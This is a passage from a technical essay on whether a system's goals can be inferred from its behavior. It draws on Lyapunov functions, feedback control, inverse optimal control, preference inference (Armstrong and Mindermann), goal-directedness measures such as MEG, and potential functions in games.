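½ ∫ |dx/dt − f(x)|² dt

where f(x) is the velocity that the system would have without noise. Following the system's own motion costs nothing, and departing from it is expensive. The quasipotential U(x) is the lowest cost at which any path can reach x, or get arbitrarily close to it. The escape time grows like exp(U/e), with U taken at the cheapest point on the edge of the basin.

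In the two-well system, the least-action path from 1 toward 0 reverses the downhill motion. This requires a departure of 2|x − x³| from the unperturbed dynamics at each point, and the total action is U = 2V. At the hump U is 0.5, which gives the same exponent as before.

The quasipotential never rises along an undisturbed trajectory, because the system can go from each state to the next at no cost. It is also unique once we specify the noise, whereas a stable system has infinitely many Lyapunov functions. This looks like progress on the question of which function reveals the goal, but the answer depends on the noise. If the noise has the same strength everywhere, U is 0.49 at x = 0.1 and 0.78 at x = 1.5. If the strength of the shocks is proportional to x, the quasipotential becomes

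U(x) = x² − 1 − 2 ln x

and the values are 3.6 and 0.44, so the ranking reverses. This second U also grows without limit near 0, so the noise never carries the system across. The quasipotential ranks states by how unlikely the noise is to bring the system there. That needn't match how bad those states are for the system, and the noise may come entirely from its surroundings.

### Returning to the same place

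Integral feedback lets a system return exactly to its target under a constant force. To see how, compare the system

dx/dt = −x + d

with a regulator that has a second variable z, which accumulates the error x:

dx/dt = −x − z + d

dz/dt = x/4

With a constant disturbance d, the first system settles at x = d. The regulator can settle only at x = 0, because z keeps changing until the error is zero. At that point z equals d and cancels the disturbance. If both systems start at rest at zero and a disturbance d = 1 begins at time 0, their errors are as follows.

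| Time | Error without accumulation | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.736 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The regulator has a Lyapunov-type function, x²/2 + 2(z − d)², which changes at the rate −x² and so never increases. An observer who recorded only the error x would see it grow for 2 units of time and then shrink. A new disturbance moves the attractor, but only in z, which the observer may not know about.

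The regulator also returns to x = 0 if someone changes its dynamics from −x to −2x, since z adjusts as needed. But it cannot correct for errors in its own sensor. If the sensor adds a constant b to every reading, the regulator accumulates x + b and settles at x = −b, much as the faulty thermostat settles 3 degrees too high.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham generalized the idea in 1976 as the internal model principle. It states that a linear regulator can reject a class of disturbances exactly, and continue to do so when its parameters change slightly, only if its feedback loop contains a model of the process that generates those disturbances. The reason is clearest when the disturbance d is constant. Once the error is zero, the regulator must still produce an output that cancels d, with no error to drive it. To do this for any d, it needs a component that can hold any constant value without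 input, as z does.

If d increases steadily at the rate r, z has to increase at the same rate, so this regulator's error settles at 4r instead of zero. Eliminating that error requires two accumulators in series, and rejecting a regular oscillation requires an internal oscillator of the same frequency.

The ability to reject constant disturbances seems like a good way to distinguish a regulator from a marble in a smooth bowl, because a steady sideways force shifts the marble's resting place, as it does a pendulum's.

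Unfortunately, the test also excludes many regulators. If a thermostat adjusts the heater only in proportion to the current error, the room settles below the set temperature in cold weather. A steam engine with a Watt governor runs slightly slower under a heavier load.

A marble can pass a test of robustness to steady forces. In a straight V-shaped groove with 45-degree walls, it rolls to the bottom from either side and then stays there under any steady sideways force smaller than its weight. The sharp corner holds it in place without an accumulator, and the internal model principle doesn't apply because the forces are nonlinear.

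Even the marble in a smooth bowl passes if the observer looks at its velocity instead of its position. Let x be the marble's velocity, z the bowl's pull toward the center, and d a steady sideways push. With suitable units, friction and curvature, the marble follows the regulator's two equations exactly. The push moves the marble up the side until the bowl's pull balances the push, and the velocity returns to zero. An observer can count this as a failure only after deciding that the marble's goal, if it has one, concerns its position.

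## Why one behavior fits many goals

An observer can know where a system settles, and how firmly, without knowing what it is trying to achieve. In the two-well example, 0.1 is the worse state under one of the functions V and W, and 1.5 is the worse state under the other. Such conflicts are unavoidable because any system with one Lyapunov function has infinitely many.

### Scales and rankings

Suppose V is a Lyapunov function and φ is a smooth function with φ(0) = 0 and a positive slope. Then φ(V) is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and by the chain rule

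dφ(V)/dt = φ′(V) × dV/dt

This derivative is negative wherever dV/dt is, so φ(V) is a Lyapunov function too. (For a global claim, φ(V) must also grow without limit, which rules out transformations that level off, such as V/(1 + V).) For dx/dt = −x, both x² and e^(x²) − 1 qualify. The state 2 is 4 times as bad as the state 1 under x² and about 31 times as bad under e^(x²) − 1, and the motion gives no reason to prefer either ratio.

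An increasing transformation changes the scale of a Lyapunov function but keeps its ranking of states. Adding another Lyapunov function can change the ranking too. If V and W both decrease toward the same attractor, so does V + cW for any positive c, because its rate of change is a sum of negative numbers. In the two-well example, V + 0.01W ranks 1.5 as worse than 0.1, and V + 0.1W reverses that ranking.

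The system's motion determines which of two states has the higher value of a Lyapunov function V only if the system passes through one of them on its way from the other. Otherwise we can choose V to rank them either way. Massera's construction computes V at a state by adding up a weight along the rest of the trajectory, and it can produce either ranking if we let the weight vary freely from state to state. Suppose p and q lie on different trajectories that end at the same equilibrium. Raising the weight in a small region around p, away from q's path, makes V(p) as large as we like and leaves V(q) unchanged.

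### One function, many paths

The reverse problem also occurs, since one Lyapunov function can fit many different motions. Take a state with two components and the equations

dx/dt = −x − wy

dy/dt = wx − y

where w is any number. For V = x² + y²,

dV/dt = 2x(−x − wy) + 2y(wx − y) = −2(x² + y²) = −2V

The terms in w cancel, so the distance from the origin shrinks like e^(−t) whatever w is, while the state turns around the origin at rate w. A system that starts at (1, 0) comes within 0.1 of the origin after about 2.3 units of time for every w, but its route depends on w.

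| w | Turn around the origin | Length of path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.90 |
| 1 | 132 degrees | 1.27 |
| 10 | 3.7 full turns | 9.04 |

Friston and Ao (2012), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, divide the motion of noisy systems in the same way. They define the value of a state as the logarithm of how likely the system is to be there in the long run, so value rises where a Lyapunov function would fall. One part of the velocity increases value, and the other circulates among states of equal value. If we add noise of equal strength in both directions to the example above, the long-run distribution is the same bell-shaped one for every w, so an observer who knew every state the system visited, but not their order, could not estimate w.

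Friston and Ao conclude that we can derive a cost from any flow but cannot specify every flow by a cost. This is right for costs that depend only on the state, which is the kind they consider. A cost that also depends on the velocity can specify the circling. Suppose a controller chooses the velocity (u₁, u₂) and pays, per unit of time,

x² + y² + (u₁ + wy)² + (u₂ − wx)²

The last two terms penalize any departure from circling at the rate w. The optimal controller follows the two equations above, and its cost-to-go is x² + y² for every w. Controllers that prefer different rates of circling therefore have the same cost-to-go, so an observer who knew the true cost-to-go still could not infer the preferred rate from it.

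### Working back from behavior to cost

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find all the costs for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control variable and costs that are quadratic with constant coefficients. His solution uses the return difference. To find it, an engineer cuts the feedback loop, feeds in a steady oscillation, and subtracts the oscillation that comes back. Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some cost of this kind if and only if the return difference is at least as large as the original oscillation at every frequency.

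The condition excludes some stable behavior. Consider a cart with position x and velocity v, where dv/dt = u and the control law is u = −x − bv. The cart settles at 0 for any positive b. At frequency ω, the squared size of the return difference is

1 + (b² − 2)/ω² + 1/ω⁴

This is at least 1 at every frequency only if b² ≥ 2. For b = 1.5, the law is optimal for the cost x² + 0.25v² + u². For b = 0.5, the matching cost would be x² − 1.75v² + u², which rewards speed and so falls outside Kalman's class.

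These equations also describe a pendulum making small swings, so a pendulum in thick oil passes Kalman's test, but the earlier pendulum with b = 0.5 fails it. The result depends, however, on which forces the observer assigns to the controller and which to the system it controls. If gravity is part of the system and friction is the only control, the law is u = −bv. That law is optimal for the cost b²v² + u² at any positive b, and the cost-to-go is a multiple of the pendulum's energy.

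Requiring constant coefficients keeps the number of matching costs small, and dropping the requirement lets in many more. Take the simplest controlled system, dx/dt = u, with the law u = −kx for some positive k. Let r(x) be any continuous weight that stays above some positive number, and let the cost per unit of time be

r(x)k²x² + r(x)u²

The law u = −kx minimizes the total for every such r. To see this, define V by V(0) = 0 and V′(x) = 2kx·r(x). Since dV/dt = 2kx·r(x)·u, we can rewrite the cost as

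r(x)(u + kx)² − dV/dt

Over a complete trajectory from x₀ to 0, the second term adds up to V(x₀), whatever the route. The first term is never negative, and it is zero throughout exactly when u = −kx.

The system moves identically under three different choices of the weight r, but the cost-to-go V differs. With r = 1, V = kx², which is 4 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 1. With r = 1 + x², V = k(x² + x⁴/2), which is 8 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 1. A weight that is much larger for positive x would make overshooting much worse than falling short.

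Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović proved a much more general result, for nonlinear systems with disturbances. A robust control Lyapunov function is a function that the controller can always make decrease, despite any disturbance within given limits. According to *Generating a robustly stabilizable class of nonlinear systems* (2021), they showed that every such function solves the equation of a meaningful game in which the controller acts to keep a cost low and an opponent chooses disturbances to raise it. So a designer who has found one of these functions can use it to build a controller and produce a cost which that controller optimizes.

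Engineers use this to design optimal controllers without solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, the usual and generally difficult way to find a cost-to-go. Krstić and Tsiotras did this for a rotating spacecraft in *Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a Rigid Spacecraft* (1999). They first constructed a control Lyapunov function and a stabilizing law, then found a cost for which their controller is optimal. It would be odd to call that cost the spacecraft's goal, since they derived it from a design that already worked.

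The numerical values of the function hardly matter for choosing actions. Freeman and Primbs (1996), in *Control Lyapunov functions*, analyze a design method that recovers the optimal control whenever the level sets of the chosen function (the sets of states where it has a given value) match those of the optimal cost-to-go. In the one-variable example, kx² and k(x² + x⁴/2) have the same level sets, each a pair of states x and −x, even though the second function increases more from x = 1 to x = 2.

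### Side effects and the choice of variables

In the examples so far, the relevant variables were already chosen. Consider a house that loses heat only through the ceiling into the attic, and from there through the roof. A heater with integral feedback holds the room at exactly 20 degrees. It is 0 degrees outside, and the ceiling and the roof each let through 100 watts per degree of temperature difference. The attic then settles at 10 degrees and the heater at 1,000 watts.

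If someone opens the attic window for a minute, all three quantities eventually return to these values. An observer who recorded only the attic would think the system was aiming at 10 degrees, and one who recorded only the heater would think it was aiming at 1,000 watts. Both would be right about the dynamics, because a side effect that depends continuously on the state converges whenever the state does. The attractor is a single point in the space of all the variables, and its coordinates include the values of the side effects.

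A lasting change in conditions can separate them.

| Conditions | Room | Attic | Heater output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 degrees | 10 degrees | 1,000 watts |
| −10 degrees outside | 20 degrees | 5 degrees | 1,500 watts |
| Ceiling lets through half as much heat | 20 degrees | 6.7 degrees | 667 watts |

Only the room's temperature stays the same. If the sensor were in the attic and set to 10 degrees, either change would leave the attic at 10 degrees and raise the room to 30.

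This doesn't quite establish that the goal is a room at 20 degrees. If someone holds a candle near the sensor, the room cools while the sensor still reads 20. Only the sensor's reading stays fixed through all of these changes, so a goal of keeping the reading at 20 fits the behavior better, even though most people would call the reading a means of keeping the room warm.

### Preferences without rationality

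All this assumes that the system is reasonably good at achieving its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior, including all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every state tries to recover both.

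Behavior alone does not restrict what the reward function could be. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior when given that reward function. One example is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behavior.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They show that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

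- The planner ignores rewards, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.

These explanations are simple because a short program can build each one from a description of the behavior, and every correct explanation has to contain that description in some form.

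A sensible explanation can also be turned into an opposite one that fits the same behavior, by reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back. This change adds very little to the program. The heater could be a competent system that aims at 20 degrees, or it could be trying to get as far from 20 degrees as possible and always doing the opposite of what would help.

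The part of the argument about absurd explanations is less secure than the part about mirror images. To conclude that a preference for simplicity favors the absurd explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible one to be clearly more complex. They offer this as a conjecture. Their reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify each bias in detail, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The mirror image needs only that a minus sign is cheap to write. (Program length also depends on the programming language, so both parts assume a reasonable one.)

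The ambiguity is a problem for someone who wants to help the person, but not for someone who only wants to predict them, since all of these explanations predict the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that observation can't rule out makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

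They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which the observer can't derive from the data. The attractor test relies on one such assumption, that a system tends to end up where it aims. This is reasonable for a thermostat but false for a patient whose hand shakes when they try to drink from a glass.

### A measure based on prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly a system's behavior supports a given goal. They start from Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), works as follows:

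1. Choose which variable counts as the system's decision, and choose a utility function as the candidate goal.
2. For each achievable level of expected utility, find the most random behavior that achieves it. This gives a prediction for every degree of competence.
3. Take the prediction that fits the actual behavior best. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's actions. Subtract the score of a uniformly random guess.

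In the paper's example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction assigns 80 percent probability to the mouse going toward the cheese and scores −0.50. A random guess scores −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

Multiplying the utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG, so the missing scale is not a problem here. MEG is also zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. But the multiplying constant can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative when the system does worse than chance. This fix assumes that the system is not perfectly incompetent, which is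 a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

The measure doesn't exclude the marble in a bowl, either. Suppose someone places the marble to the left or right of the bottom at random, and we treat the direction it rolls as its decision. It always rolls toward the bottom, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The score doesn't depend on whether the marble really decides anything, because MEG takes the choice of decision variable as given.

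An experiment in the same paper shows how a wrong goal can score higher than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. They enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four and calculated the optimal behavior each time. MEG for the true goal fell as the region grew, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When they searched over many possible utility functions instead, MEG stayed high. The optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of only those squares explains its behavior better than its actual goal does.

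Intermediate steps toward a goal cause a similar confusion. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variables, and nothing else links the two, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the outcome. An agent that cares about next week will therefore look at least as interested in tomorrow. This lets an observer detect that a system has some goal without waiting for the final outcome, but it makes it harder to tell which goal the system has.

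### Is the answer in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections are variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed in the black hole case depends on how the observer sets up the model.

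MEG handles both cases. If every action leads to the same utility, the most random behavior that achieves it is the uniform one, so the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for the goal, not as evidence that the goal is absent. For example, watching a mouse fall into a black hole doesn't show whether it wanted to, because it would have fallen in whatever it did.

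Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or an end to its hunger. It may want the cheese now or for later. For any description of the goal, we can add one more condition that the behavior also satisfies, and the observer then has two goals to choose between. CliffWorld's nearest squares are an example.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that decide at the same moment, each taking account of the other. Their decisions form a loop in the causal diagram, which MEG's framework doesn't allow. Methods from game theory can handle the loop, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits what we can compute, but it doesn't show that goal-directedness is subjective, just as the difficulty of forecasting the weather doesn't show that the weather is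 subjective.

Looking inside a system may not reveal which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that so many different sets of weights can carry out the same task that a goal has no recognizable signature. The failure of two kinds of classifier on raw weights is weak evidence for such a general claim, and they acknowledge that the classifiers may be at fault.

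Their main argument is philosophical. Dennett holds that several attributions of goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They argue that a measurement based on this view shows only how well a system fits the model someone used to describe it.

The best reply is that a quantity can depend on a choice and still be objective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the ground or to another train, but once we specify which, everyone who measures it gets the same number. Likewise, two observers who agree on the decision variable, the candidate goals and the range of situations will calculate the same MEG. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the choice of variables matters a great deal, and note that every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard mainly want researchers to state their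 assumptions, and don't regard such measures as useless.

This reply keeps the measurement but gives up the idea that behavior identifies a single goal. It also needs some way to choose between descriptions, or an observer could pick whichever one gives the desired answer. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might do this, since a true goal should still predict behavior when conditions change, unlike a spurious goal that merely accompanied the true one.

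### Interventions that narrow the candidates

Changing the price of an action can separate costs that fit the original behavior equally well. Suppose the controller with dx/dt = u has to pay an extra u² for its effort. If it still minimizes its total cost, the new law is

u = −kx√(r(x)/(r(x) + 1))

With r = 1, the controller now corrects every error at 71 percent of its former speed. With r = 1 + x², the figure is 82 percent at x = 1 and 91 percent at x = 2.

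If the system can choose between gambles, that choice would also work. For example, it could choose between a certain start at 1 and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of starting at 2 and an 80 percent chance of starting at 0. The gamble is better with r = 1, where state 2 is 4 times as costly as state 1, but the certain start is better with r = 1 + x², where state 2 is 8 times as costly.

These tests work only on systems that respond to the new costs. A controller with the law u = −kx built in would behave as before, as would a marble in a bowl of syrup. The observer would then have no evidence for either weight, and some reason to doubt that the system was minimizing a cost at all.

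To tell a goal from a side effect or an intermediate step, the observer has to break the link between them, as insulating the ceiling does for the room and the attic. In CliffWorld, the observer could block the nearest goal squares. An agent with the wider goal would then go to the remaining ones, while an agent that wanted only the nearest squares would have no reason to. Training can produce policies with attractors nobody intended, and for those policies this kind of test matters more than a long record of normal operation.

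Some ambiguities remain after every such test. No experiment can distinguish a utility function from the same function multiplied by 2, but this is harmless because the same actions maximize both. Experiments also can't distinguish a system that pursues a goal competently from one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for achieving it, because both respond to every intervention in the same way. We can rule out the second explanation only by assuming that the system is competent.

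Interventions can also single out something few people would call the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If an experimenter puts a yellow block and a piece of white cheese in the maze, the mouse goes to the block. The experiment shows that yellow guides the mouse, much as the candle shows that the sensor's reading guides the heater. Bedau's account ties goals to what benefits the animal, so the goal could still be cheese, and the mouse would have gone to the block by mistake.

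## Goal-seekers that do not settle

A patient whose hand shakes while reaching for a glass of water has a goal but no attractor, and a faulty controller is a natural explanation. Even without such a fault, players who respond sensibly to one another can keep changing their strategies forever, and a group can settle in a state that none of its members was aiming for. People also pursue things that don't exist or that have no upper limit.

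### Rock-paper-scissors

Take a large population whose members play rock, paper or scissors against random opponents. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Let r, p and s be the shares of the population playing each move. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it scores s − p on average. The replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection, makes each share grow at a rate equal to its score minus the population's average score. That average is always 0 here, because every win is someone else's loss. So

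dr/dt = r(s − p)

dp/dt = p(r − s)

ds/dt = s(p − r)

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. The three shares have growth rates of s − p, r − s and p − r, which add up to zero, so the product of the shares never changes. At equal shares, the product is 1/27, or about 0.037. A population that starts with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 keeps a product of 0.03125, so it can never reach equal shares and circles around them.

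| Time | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 11.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No function of the shares can fall all the way round this loop, because the population returns to its starting state. Conley's theorem doesn't help either, because small shifts can carry the population from any loop to any other, which makes Conley's function constant. After a push, the population stays on its new loop, much as a frictionless pendulum keeps swinging at its new amplitude.

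Bedau notes that the older behavioral theories also count systems as goal-directed if they only oscillate around their goals. Each share averages exactly one third over a cycle, so by that standard the population is directed at equal shares. But the long-run average of any repeating motion settles, including that of a frictionless pendulum's angle, and no member of the population is trying to bring about equal shares.

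### What the players are still improving

The same equations describe two players who keep adjusting the probabilities of their moves, if both start with the same probabilities. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a broad family of learning rules that includes this one in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. Under these rules, each player keeps a running total of what each move would have earned so far. The player then chooses the probabilities that maximize the expected total minus a penalty, which usually discourages relying on a single move.

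They proved a general result about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. If the game has a Nash equilibrium that uses every available move, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result also holds when the two players use different penalties, and for networks of players in which each pair of neighbors plays a zero-sum game.

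The proof uses the fact that each move's running total grows at a rate that depends on what the opponent does, not on the player's own mix. A cloud of starting states, described by the differences between these totals, therefore keeps its volume as it moves and can't shrink to a point. A quantity G, which stays constant along each trajectory, also confines it to a bounded region. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that bounded, volume-preserving motion keeps returning close to where it started.

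G is constant because changes in the two players' contributions to it cancel. Each contribution changes at a rate equal to the player's current payoff minus what the equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponent. In a zero-sum game, each of these payoffs is the negative of the other player's corresponding payoff, so the two rates add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors under the replicator dynamics, a player's contribution is minus one third of the logarithm of the product of that player's three probabilities.

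The players are nevertheless learning something. A player's regret is the average payoff the best fixed strategy would have earned so far, minus the average payoff the player earned. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does. In the example, always playing paper would have earned ln(current share of paper / starting share of paper) more in total than the player did. The same holds for every other move, and no share ever more than doubles, so the difference never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. After 100 units of time, regret is below 0.007.

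Regret can't replace the missing Lyapunov function, because it depends on the whole history of play, not just the current state. It also gives little information about where play is going. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that convergent, recurrent and even chaotic systems can all keep regret equally low.

An observer can sometimes detect part of what the players are doing, namely abandoning moves that no Nash equilibrium uses. Suppose we add a fourth move that loses to the other three. No equilibrium uses it, and as long as its share d is above zero, the product of the other three shares grows at the relative rate 3d. The negative of that product therefore falls until the fourth move has practically disappeared, after which the players circle among the other three. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that G falls in zero-sum games with no equilibrium that uses every move,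 as the players abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses. Play can converge to a single state only if the game has just one equilibrium and each player uses only one move in that equilibrium.

The result changes when the players learn in steps, as software does. In the discrete version of the replicator rule, each player multiplies the probability of every move by e raised to its latest payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. From the same start, the product of the three probabilities falls from 0.03125 to 0.0298 in one step and keeps falling toward zero. The product is now a decreasing function, with a basin that covers every mix of all three moves except equal shares. But it decreases toward the edge of the state space, where at least one move has nearly vanished, and neither player is trying to reach that edge, only to win.

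### A decreasing function that is nobody's goal

Two drivers each choose between two roads. Road A takes each driver as many minutes as there are drivers on it, while road B always takes 2.1 minutes. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal found a function, now called a potential, that falls whenever a driver in a game like this switches to a faster road. The function adds up the travel times drivers would have if they joined each road one at a time and each driver's time were fixed on joining. Two drivers on road A therefore contribute 1 + 2 = 3 minutes, although each of them actually takes 2 minutes.

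| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | What each pays | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.1 and 2.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 3 | 4 |

When one driver is on each road, the driver on B can lower their own cost by 0.1 by moving to A. The potential falls by the same amount, from 3.1 to 3. The move also raises the other driver's cost by 1, which the potential does not include, so the total cost rises from 3.1 to 4.

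This game is a *congestion game*, in which the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) explains that when a player switches in any congestion game, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. Each cost-reducing switch therefore lowers the potential, and since there are finitely many states, any run of such switches must end at a local minimum, where no player can reduce their cost by switching alone. The paper treats finding the state with the lowest potential and finding the state with the lowest total cost as separate problems.

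The pair of drivers passes the attractor test. If they switch one at a time, both end up on A from every starting state, and a driver moved back to B returns to A. The potential is lowest when both are on A, but each driver would rather have A to themselves, and sharing A isn't best for the pair either. The gap between the total cost when everyone is on A and the total cost of a better split can be large. With 100 drivers and a road B that costs 100.1, everyone ends up on A at a total cost of 10,000, whereas an even split would cost 7,505.

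*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) gives a more favorable account of what a potential measures. It splits a game into component games, each with a set of active players whose choices affect its payoffs. A potential exists if and only if the active players in each component have identical payoffs, and it is the sum of those shared payoffs. In the road example, each driver's delay is 1 on A or 2.1 on B, plus an extra 1 if both use A. When both use A, the potential counts this extra delay once, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The total delay counts it twice because both drivers experience it.

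The potential includes the drivers' common interest in avoiding the extra delay. But it also includes each driver's private cost, which the other driver doesn't care about, so it seems wrong to call the whole sum their shared goal.

Economists have asked a similar question about competing firms. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, derives conditions under which a few selfish firms behave as if a single agent were maximizing a "fictitious" objective. For example, suppose two firms with no costs produce quantities x and y, and the price is 12 − x − y. The function

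12(x + y) − x² − y² − xy

rises whenever a firm changes its own output in a way that increases its own profit. It is highest when each firm produces 4. Their joint profit is then 32, although they could earn 36 by producing 6 between them. Consumers and firms together would gain most from a total output of 12. The firms behave as if they were maximizing something, but it is neither their joint profit nor the welfare of society.

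Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved a game-theory counterpart of the converse theorems. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (2026) states it as the result that every sequence of self-improving moves must end if and only if some function of the players' choices changes in the same direction with every such move. If a game has finitely many states and no such sequence can go on forever, we can construct the function by counting the moves in the longest sequence from each state. For the two drivers, the count is 2 when both are on B, 1 when they split and 0 when both are on A. The count falls with every improving move, as Rosenthal's potential does, but it contains even less information about what the drivers want.

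Rock-paper-scissors has no such function, even if the players make definite choices and switch one at a time. If the first player has rock and the second has paper, the first does better by switching to scissors. The second then does better by switching to rock, and after six such switches they are back where they started.

*Congestion games with player-specific payoff functions* shows that congestion games can also cycle if players differ in how much crowding bothers them, even when each player always switches to their best option. A Nash equilibrium still exists, and from every starting point at least one sequence of best switches leads to it. So even if every player has a clear goal, whether the group has a decreasing function can depend on how alike the players are.

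### Holding the other players fixed

An obvious fix is to test one agent at a time while holding the others' strategies fixed. If one rock-paper-scissors player keeps to 50 percent rock, 25 percent paper and 25 percent scissors, then rock earns the other player 0 on average, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. The other player shifts toward paper, and the gap between 0.25 and that player's expected payoff is now a Lyapunov function. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the three payoffs, weighted by the player's current mix.

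If the opponent is frozen at mostly paper, scissors becomes the attractor, and if the opponent is frozen at mostly scissors, rock does. Each experiment alone shows only a preference for one move, but together they strongly suggest that the player wants to win. In the road game, the same method recovers each driver's own cost, so the potential isn't needed. A driver moves to road A whichever road the other driver is on, and raising the price of A would show whether the driver prefers the road itself or wants the saving.

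The repair fails when the frozen opponent plays all three moves equally often. Every strategy then earns 0, so the player has no reason to change strategy and the test detects nothing at the Nash equilibrium. The frozen game is also a poor guide to the real one. A player who starts with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 needs about 12 units of time to reach 90 percent paper against the frozen opponent, but when both players can change strategy, they complete a full cycle in 11.3.

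Some goals make sense only because other people react. A shopkeeper may keep prices low to discourage a rival from opening next door. If an experimenter fixed the rival's decision in advance, the shopkeeper would have no reason to keep prices low and would appear to want only today's profit.

### Missing and impossible goals

A single agent can have a goal without an attractor if it seeks something that doesn't exist. Lee and McShea recount the philosopher Israel Scheffler's objection to defining goals through feedback in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020). His objection is that people have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, but an object that doesn't exist can't send back signals to correct their course.

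*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer. It argues that markers for a goal, rather than the goal itself, start and stop goal-directed actions. Blood platelets, for example, have no receptor for injuries. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Likewise, old maps and legends can guide someone looking for the Holy Grail even if it doesn't exist.

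Markers explain how the search can work, but they don't supply an attractor at the goal. Suppose the seeker plans to search 100 caves. The number of caves left falls from 100 to 0, and the seeker finds nothing. The same function falls for a surveyor who aims to visit every cave. An experimenter could tell them apart by leaving a convincing cup in the 37th cave, where the seeker would stop and the surveyor would go on.

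Tugby calls the general difficulty the problem of failure, and discusses this kind of remedy, which appeals to what an agent would do in other circumstances. The remedy can give an agent too many goals or miss its real one. In another of Scheffler's examples, a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. It would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go after a bowl of cream, so the remedy makes cream a goal too. And if the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, the cat would never catch the mouse, so the remedy would miss the goal it has now.

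Andrew Woodfield considered adding the condition that no obstacles get in the way. Tugby objects that we can't list every obstacle in advance, and that defining an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome makes the claim trivial. Basins of attraction have a similar weakness because, by definition, a system reaches its attractor from anywhere in the basin. But the claim that the basin includes every position within ten meters of the mouse, with nobody else in the room, is not trivial. An attractor theory therefore has to state the range of conditions without mentioning the outcome. Even a reasonable range can still give the wrong answer in particular cases, as the salmon example shows.

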